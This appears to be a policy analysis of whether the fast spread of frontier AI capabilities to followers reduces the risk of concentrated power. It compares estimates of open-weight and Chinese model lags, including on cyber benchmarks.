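# Capability diffusion as evidence against dangerous concentration in frontier AI

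## Frontier share and the argument that fast copying makes it harmless

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system whose abilities match, or nearly match, the best any developer has reached at the time. Training one takes staff with scarce skills and huge numbers of specialised chips, so only a few companies do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so the frontier (the highest capability any developer has reached) can be some way ahead of the public frontier, which counts only released models.

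Frontier share is the fraction of top-level AI capability, or of the models at the frontier, that one company or a small group controls at a given moment. A high share alarms people who fear that AI could put political power into very few hands. The usual reply is that rivals copy quickly, so if only one company has a capability this winter, several will have it by summer. Researchers use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a capability from the developer that reached it first (the leader) to those that reach it later (the followers). In this reply, diffusion is a counter-indicator, an observation that lowers the concern another indicator raises.

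### What the share counts

The share of frontier models that are closed depends on which models are counted. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index of benchmark results on 1 September 2026 were closed, meaning that their developers kept the models' inner workings private. The next four were open for anyone to download, so closed models made up all of the top four but half of the top eight.

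Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power ("compute") at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But owners rent much of it out. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together were probably using less than half.

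Revenue can also diverge from capability. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) put the combined share of OpenAI and its partner Microsoft at 69% of generative AI spending at the end of 2023. By September 2024, 14 companies had models that outscored OpenAI's original GPT-4, which no other company had matched a year earlier.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Chip ownership was becoming more concentrated while the number of developers offering language models for reasoning, coding and similar work was growing. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 9 such developers in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026.

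### Why people worried about power watch it

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought gave the political reason in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Advanced AI may become very good at tasks that help someone seize a country, such as hacking and weapons research. Different groups can keep one another in check if everyone has those abilities, but not if only a handful of people do. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, adds that large undertakings have always needed many willing people, and that an AI workforce could remove the need to persuade them.

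A high frontier share is not in itself an extreme concentration of power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for that: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can reverse it. Frontier share is much weaker evidence about whether power will become entrenched than about whether a group is acquiring it, and the argument from fast copying starts from that weakness.

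### How a capability spreads

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, modify them and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall them after release. Open weights alone do not make a model fully open source. The standard definition also requires an account of the training data, and Mozilla's analysts found that none of the sixteen notable open releases they checked met this requirement.

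Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, usually to pass on some of a stronger model's ability. Companies routinely distil their own models, but disputes arise when they distil a rival's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that distillation needs far less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, though not level with them.

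Competitors can also catch up by fast following, which means reproducing an advance through their own research and training once they know it is possible. Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model in third place on a popular leaderboard within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the field is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite sum", which is a large qualification.

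### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier share is a snapshot. It records who is ahead on one date.
2. A lead in capability gives its owner power over others only if the lead lasts.
3. Followers match leaders within months.
4. So while diffusion is fast, a high share is only weak evidence of dangerous concentration.
5. If diffusion slows, the same share becomes strong evidence of it, and people should be alarmed.

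Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 3 is empirical, and people can check it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, for instance, lists an average lag of four months behind closed models for the first part of 2026. But the premise is also vague, because it doesn't specify which followers count or what they have to match. In May 2026 Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* treats that release as superseding his estimate, but a model can catch up on general benchmarks and still be behind in cyber capabilities.

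Premise 2 is about politics, and leaderboards can't show how long an advantage must last before its owner can do something irreversible with it. Statement 4 has the same uncertainty. Statement 5 also assumes that outsiders would notice the slowdown while they could still act on it.

### Contestable markets

Economists had a similar dispute in the early 1980s. The standard view was that markets perform worse the fewer sellers they have. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued that performance depends on how easily a new seller could enter. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol 1982) defines a contestable market as one with absolutely free entry and costless exit. Entry is free when a newcomer has no disadvantage in technique or in the quality buyers perceive. Exit is costless when a firm that leaves can recover whatever it spent to enter.

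If a single firm in such a market charges more than its costs justify, a newcomer can make the same product at the same cost, charge slightly less, take the customers, and leave with its profit before the first firm can change its prices. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. The threat of it is enough to hold prices down, because newcomers stay out only when the price leaves no excess profit. Even a firm with every customer in the market therefore earns just a normal return.

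The result depends on entry being both fast and cheap. Let *m* be what an entrant would earn per month at the incumbent's present price, *T* the number of months before the incumbent responds, and *S* the money the entrant can never recover. As a rough rule, entry pays only if *m* × *T* is greater than *S*. In Baumol's ideal market *S* is zero, so entry pays even if the incumbent responds very quickly. But an AI company that sinks $1 billion into training and then earns $100 million a month (both figures are invented) needs ten months to break even. If the leader responds with a better model after three months, the entrant has earned $300 million and lost $700 million overall. Even if entry is cheap, only the prospect of a rival restrains the leader while that rival is still building.

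Frontier AI is far from the ideal. The OECD's economists report that the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026. They also find that developers stay on what they call the AI economic frontier for only a few months, which they interpret as competitive pressure. They are right, but these short stays also reduce *T*, which makes entry less attractive for anyone who has to pay full price. Distillation and open weights make entry more attractive by reducing *S*.

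American competition law similarly considers how long market power lasts as well as market share. According to the US Department of Justice, showing monopoly power conventionally requires a high market share and entry barriers that let the firm use its power "for an appreciable period". Judges have disagreed about how far easy entry can excuse a high share. In *United States v. Syufy Enterprises*, a cinema owner had bought out its competitors and held 100% of the first-run film market in Las Vegas in 1985. One judge, writing separately, disagreed that a lack of entry barriers was enough to settle the question and wanted the court to consider the size of the share too.

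The analogy with markets has a limit. When a new seller undercuts a monopolist, customers switch and the price falls, which undoes the harm. But a company that used three months of AI superiority to cripple its rivals' systems, or to plant software under its control in an army, would keep what it had gained after everyone else caught up.

### Two industries with the same share

Imagine a list of 100 demanding tasks that at least one AI system can do today. In each of two industries, one firm alone can do 80 of them and its rivals can do only the other 20, so each leader has a frontier share of 80%. In one industry, followers take three months to reproduce whatever the leader does, while in the other they take five years.

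After three months, rivals in the fast industry can do all 100 tasks. In the slow one, if the leader acquired its 80 at an even pace, rivals have picked up about four more, and the leader still has 76 to itself. The fast leader may have gained new abilities by then, so a new list could again show 80%, but for different tasks. A ministry that distrusts the fast leader's product or dislikes its terms can buy the same abilities elsewhere after three months, while in the slow industry it would have to wait longer than most governments stay in office.

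So far this favours the argument, because the same frontier share describes two very different situations that only the lag distinguishes. But on the day of the count both leaders are equally far ahead in capability, and the fast leader gained that lead twenty times as quickly. Only the slow leader has time to seize power if doing so takes two years, but both have time if it takes two months.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue against taking comfort from short lags. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress (at recent rates) in the first four months. At that pace, a three-month lead would equal more than two years of ordinary progress. The estimate is one researcher's forecast about conditions that had not yet arrived, so it is not evidence that present leads are dangerous.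 But it does show that the significance of a lag measured in months depends on how fast the leader is progressing.

### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, published the best-known version of the argument in August 2025. He wrote that the leading models were clustering around similar scores and that five American companies kept overtaking one another, which should not happen if one of them were pulling far ahead. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post approvingly on Marginal Revolution as *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks added that "this could change", so the post contains both halves of the argument.

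The leading models were closely clustered in September 2024. By Korinek and Vipra's figures, human judges comparing answers blind would have preferred the top-ranked model to the fifth-ranked one only about 57% of the time. The two economists still expect economies of scale to push the market towards concentration, and they warn that whoever controls a far more capable AI could gain power well outside the economy.

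Advocates of open models emphasize access. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter backed by Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, among others, argues that open weights create competition at every layer of the industry and so keep the gains from concentrating in a few hands. Many of the signatories sell the chips, hosting or applications that open models need. The software developer Alderson warns in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that without open models as a floor, a few companies could gain a historic concentration of wealth and power.

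Amodei, whose company sells closed models, accepts that open weights strengthen competition for some uses but denies that they solve the problem. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) summarises an August 2026 post in which Amodei traced the concentration to scaling, the tendency of models to improve as developers put more resources into them. On this view, open weights merely shift power to whoever has the most chips. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Sacks's retort that AI is "too powerful to centralize". This does not answer Amodei's point about chips, because open weights do not give users data centres, and chip ownership has been growing more concentrated.

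Sacks has not always found diffusion reassuring either. When Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard in July 2026, he called it "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A follower had caught up, as premise 3 predicts, but Sacks was worried by it, even though he had welcomed a balance of power among American companies.

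Competition scholars raise a separate problem of timing. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* argues from the long cases against the big technology platforms that keeping a market contestable is far easier than making it contestable again. If the same is true of frontier AI, a regulator who waits for diffusion to slow before worrying about a high share will face the harder task of restoring contestability.

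## Measuring how many months followers are behind

A regulator can't tell that diffusion is slowing without knowing its normal speed. The usual measure is the lag, the number of months since the leaders reached the capability that the best follower has now. Estimates from 2026 range from under two months to more than eight, and some of the widest disagreements are about the same model.

### Two dates and a subtraction

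To measure the release lag, an analyst picks a scale of capability, such as the average score on a set of tests, and records each model's score and release date. The analyst then finds the first date on which a leader's public model scored at least as high as the best follower, and subtracts it from that follower's release date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which covers 324 open-weight models, gives the formula as gap = D − T, where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached the same score.

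*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The release lag was 64 days, counted from the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that level.

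On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and still scored 337. The running lag is the time since the leaders first reached the best follower's current level, which they did with Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. The lag had grown by one day each day over the previous 29 days because Kimi K3.1 Pro had not changed.

The capability gap is the difference in scores on a single day. By 3 December Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka made the same comparison for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

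| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 4 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| First closed model at that level | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Release lag | 64 days | 175 days |
| Lag on 3 December | 93 days | 177 days |
| Capability gap on 3 December | 31 points | 45 points |

Ergo was about one and a half times as far behind as Kimi when measured in points, but nearly twice as far behind when measured in days on 3 December. The ratios differ because the leaders did not gain points at a steady rate.

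A running lag rises by one day every day and drops when a better follower appears. Suppose a new best follower arrives every two months, always three months behind the leaders. The running lag then climbs from three months to five, falls back to three, and averages four. Two analysts could therefore report lags of three and four months for the same industry, if one measures the lag only when a new best follower arrives and the other averages it over time.

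The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. Customers could already use it through Moonshot's apps and API, but *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company could yet check its published results. Using the launch date gives a lag of 52 days, while using the date for the weights gives 64. The launch date is better for judging whether Moonshot had caught up, while the later date shows when other people could run the model on their own machines.

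All these lags are backward-looking. The argument from fast copying depends on how long the leaders' present advantage will last, which nobody can measure until the followers catch up. The two lags can differ widely. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimated that the best Chinese model of July 2026 was about five months behind on a backward-looking measure. Extending past trends, it forecast that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after that model's April launch.

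### Combining many tests into one score

A single test is a poor way to compare models because weak models all fail if it is hard, strong models all pass if it is easy, and different models have often taken different tests. Many analysts therefore use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, uses a simple version. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and gives each one an ability θ. Each question or task has a difficulty δ. The probability that a model succeeds is

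p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The probability p is 0.73 when ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 0.88 when it is two units higher. Nobody observes θ or δ directly, so software adjusts the values for all models and tasks until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible. Because the software estimates difficulty too, taking harder tests doesn't in itself lower a model's estimated ability.

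CAISI then rescales the abilities so that an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. In its May 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

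The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that each benchmark has a difficulty δ, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score for a model of capability θ is roughly σ(α(θ − δ)). A benchmark with a steep slope is good at separating models of similar ability.

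Other indexes skip this modelling and use weights their makers choose. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight in its Intelligence Index to agent tasks and short coding problems, according to the same article. The article's author prefers the ECI for general capability but accepts that the Artificial Analysis ranking matches users' experience well.

### What the main estimates measure

In October 2025 Epoch AI plotted the best closed-model and open-weight scores over time. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the time open models took to reach each level. This lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and Epoch AI reported it as three months in the headline. An open model counted as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. For instance, DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counted as matching GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14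 months.

Epoch AI used a different procedure for the May 2026 estimate of four months. It calculated how far behind the best available open-weight model was on each day from 1 January to 28 May, then averaged those lags. It used a generous rule for matching open models to older closed ones. It recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results, and an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

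The two figures are poor evidence that diffusion slowed, although Epoch AI described the May gap as slightly larger than the October one. The procedure changed between the two estimates, which weakens the comparison, and the May estimate of four months is well inside the October confidence interval.

The capability gap offers a rough check on the estimated lag. The gap averaged 8 ECI points in the May study, and Epoch AI has found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the leaders need about seven months to gain 8 points, which is closer to the strict figure of six months than to the headline figure of four.

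The measured lag also depends on which followers are counted. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The lag for open-weight models has at times been much shorter, because some of the best open models were American. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on the ECI, which eliminated the open-weight lag but did not bring any Chinese developer closer to the frontier.

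Mozilla's analysts used a more concrete scale from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and put open models about 4.4 months behind. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If a closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, its open counterpart can manage tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla's fit also has open models' task length doubling faster, every 3.9 months, so the lag would shrink if both trends held.

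CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, twice Epoch AI's headline estimate from the same month. CAISI's more recent *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave a lower estimate. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

| Estimate | Followers | Scale | What it measures | Lag |
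|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight | ECI | Average time to reach each level | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight | ECI | Average running lag | 4 months, or 6 with strict matching |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese | CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro at release | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Chinese | CAISI's revised tests | GLM-5.2 at release | 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight | METR task length | Distance between fitted trends | 4.4 months |
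| Raschka, December 2026 | Open-weight | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2.1 months |

### DeepSeek V4: two months or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. On the tests in its own technical report, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were 78 and 50 days old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on 7 August 2025. The estimated lag was therefore about two months using the tests DeepSeek chose and more than eight months using those CAISI chose.

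CAISI's scores show where the difference arose. Two of its nine tests were held out, meaning their questions were not public, so developers could not have trained on them.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Held out | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Held out | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
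| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on most of the science and mathematics tests. It was 14 to 17 points behind on the first three tests in the table, including both held-out tests. This raises the suspicion that its developers may have tuned it to public tests, by training on similar questions or by choosing the version that scored best. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models generally do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, and suggests this kind of tuning as a plausible reason. It warns that its estimates may understate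 the lag as a result.

A comparison of 17 benchmarks found a similar split. The analysts measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing the same. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Closed developers may have had some exposure to a few of the private tests, which would exaggerate the lag on private benchmarks.

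Tuning can't explain all of the six-month disagreement, though. DeepSeek V4 did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond even though its questions are public. DeepSeek left that test out of its report, so some of the disagreement comes from which abilities each side measured. The mathematics tests add little because every model in the table scored at least 92% on them, leaving almost no room for a better model to score higher.

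### Objections to CAISI's figure

CAISI, which chose the tests, is part of a government that sees China as a rival. It says it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. That rules out one kind of bias, but the suite could still favor tasks that American models do well. DeepSeek had at least as much reason to choose tests that made its models look good, and CAISI does not say that DeepSeek made a similar commitment.

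Outsiders also cannot inspect PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. This drawback is hard to avoid because publishing the questions would let developers train on them.

The weighting is open to dispute too. CAISI weighted five domains equally, and the only abstract reasoning test it ran on DeepSeek V4 was ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, so that test counted as much as all three mathematics tests combined. Someone who cares mainly about science and mathematics could reasonably choose weights that make DeepSeek V4 look much closer to the frontier.

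A more technical objection is that the formula gives each model only one ability, θ, so a model with a higher θ should have a better chance on every task. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than DeepSeek V4 overall, but DeepSeek V4 did better on four of the nine tests. Some of those differences are small enough to be noise, but the pattern suggests that the two models have different strengths, which one number cannot represent. The ECI has the same weakness. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing. CAISI's May analysis, for example, had just 35 models in place of students, and many came from the same few companies.

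None of this makes the two-month figure more believable. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 itself with the developer's recommended settings and checked its set-up by reproducing the company's published GPQA-Diamond result, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the low scores on other tests. Eight months is best read as the lag on a broad mix of tests, including some the developer could not prepare for, and should not be applied to every ability.

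### How much the scale matters

The estimated lag can depend heavily on the scale used to measure capability, as it did for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. A follower's score rarely equals a leader's exactly, so *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* compared Kimi K3 on each scale with two closed models, one that scored lower and one that scored higher. The older, weaker model gives the longer lag, and the newer, stronger one gives the shorter lag. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind based on a preliminary ECI score, which fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro.

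The article also fitted trend lines to American and Chinese models, which gave lags of 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI. Trend lines are less sensitive to the timing of a single release, but they are slow to reflect a real jump. If Chinese models began catching up faster with Kimi K3, these estimates are too high.

*On Kimi K3* uses judgement to estimate a lag of at least four months, with a median guess of six. It adds that this is fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". When leaders progress faster, the lag can shorten while the capability gap stays the same or even widens.

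The measured lag varies even more between individual tests. Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in July, where people compare web pages built by different models, so it had no lag there. But its lag was long on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics questions. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39% of the problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. An average of the two lags would misstate how far behind Kimi K3 was on either test.

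The scale can change which follower looks closer to the frontier. On the Artificial Analysis index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind at its release and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. CAISI's figures put them in the opposite order, with DeepSeek V4 at eight months and GLM-5.2 at six. In June, open models therefore appeared to be falling further behind on the first index but catching up on CAISI's measure.

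The apparent gain in CAISI's figures may partly reflect changes to the test suite. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 was well behind, and added ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. On PortBench, the only held-out capability test used in both evaluations, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. That difference is well within the margin of error, so PortBench shows no improvement. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

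Keeping the same tests for years does not work either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no single set can measure the gap across all eras. For example, the current Artificial Analysis index uses tests hard enough for today's models, and 2023 models score so low on them that their order is partly noise. The 9.8-month lag that *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 is therefore less reliable than its figures for 2026.

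### The most recent figures

Epoch AI has not updated its general estimate since May, but it has since published lags for narrower abilities. In September it found open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for hacking skills. Together with CAISI's six-month estimate for GLM-5.2, these findings make about six months a more defensible working figure for the second half of 2026 than two or three.

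Kimi K3.1 Pro could justify a lower figure. Its release lag was 64 days, a month shorter than the 95 days Raschka calculated for Kimi K3 on the same index, where the best American open-weight model was still almost six months behind. But Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on another index from the same firm, compared with about five months on the ECI. A score for K3.1 Pro on PortBench, or on another test that Moonshot has never seen, would be better evidence that the lag has shortened.

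## Checking the lag on capabilities that confer power

The working figure of about six months for the lag is an average across mathematics, science, programming and other skills, most of which would be of little use to someone trying to seize power. If followers catch up quickly at mathematics but slowly at hacking, the average makes diffusion look more reassuring than it is. It could also make diffusion look less reassuring than it is, if followers catch up faster at hacking than at most other skills.

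### Five capabilities and the evidence on each

AI that is skilled at cyber operations could let a company or state break into the systems that governments, banks and armies depend on. AI that carries out long tasks alone could replace staff who might refuse to cooperate. AI that does AI research could extend a lead in all the other capabilities. Persuasive AI could win over voters or officials, and AI that plans military operations could help a small force defeat a larger one.

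The evidence is best for cyber capabilities, where there are several independent estimates of the lag. For long autonomous tasks, Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data, and some cyber tests also run for many hours. The main estimates from Epoch AI, CAISI and Mozilla don't include separate figures for AI research, persuasion or military planning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, covers some of these abilities in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* but does not give a lag for each. The report describes tests of simplified AI research and finds that models are becoming more persuasive. It gives a gap of four to eight months between open and closed models, but that figure comes from external data on overall performance. The report's list of test domains does not include military planning.

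### AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test to compare two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed ones.

The first was a set of 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in software. The easiest 18 suit someone with technical training but little security experience, while the hardest eight typically require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

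The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

AISI summarised the lag as four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on the network test, where it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and was behind the cyber frontier even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, though, because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks.

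The improvement since 2025 also shows only that open models caught up with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would reproduce those jumps.

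### Kimi K3 against the leaders

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out three months after those jumps. It ranked close to the leaders on general tests, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind them in cyber capabilities.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
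| The Last Ones, average progress | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

ExploitBench measures how serious an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most severe outcome lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026) gives an average of 76% for the leading American models.

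The score counts partial progress, so Kimi K3 earned almost a third of the marks without ever reaching the most severe outcome. Even an average within one domain can therefore hide whether a model reaches that outcome, which is the difference that matters most to anyone worried about power.

The assessment gives no lag in months, and the lag depends on what counts as catching up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, and Kimi K3 completed it in July, about three months later. But Kimi K3 succeeded only once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3 had not reached the most severe outcome on ExploitBench, so no lag could be calculated for it.

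The two institutes called these results preliminary. The way they had to host Kimi K3 limited them to a selection of tests, and their overall cyber score for the model came from ExploitBench alone. The Last Ones is also easier than a real target because it has no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker.

### GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's estimate

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was much closer to the leaders. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported that it scored 54% on ExploitBench, compared with 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws, GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 at about 84%. These are the developer's own figures, so they are not strictly comparable with the governments' results.

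The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading closed models.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which likened GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in stressing the dangers of open ones. But Nathan Lambert, who has argued that people exaggerate those dangers, agrees that GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold.

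In October Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, using Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model turns flaws into attacks. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 is weaker at this than at finding flaws, so an index that gave more weight to finding flaws would probably give a shorter lag.

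It is less clear how much power a lead of this size confers. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. If he was right, five months of sole access to the same ability probably gave Anthropic no decisive advantage either. Lambert still largely held this view at the end of October, but a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures had made him nervous about it.

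In any case, the effects of an open release are weak evidence of what would happen if only one company had the model. Defenders could not simply download it, as they can after an open release, and would need the company's permission to use it. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, but another leading company might not do the same.

The leading models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A follower that can now finish The Last Ones would still have to solve this harder network to catch up.

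### Whether cyber lags behind the average

| Followers | General lag | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months (CAISI) | 5 months on narrow tasks, over 7 on the network (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months (CAISI) | 4 months (CAISI); 4 on narrow tasks, almost 7 on the network (AISI) |
| Best open-weight models | 4 months, or 6 with strict matching (Epoch AI, May) | 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI, October) |

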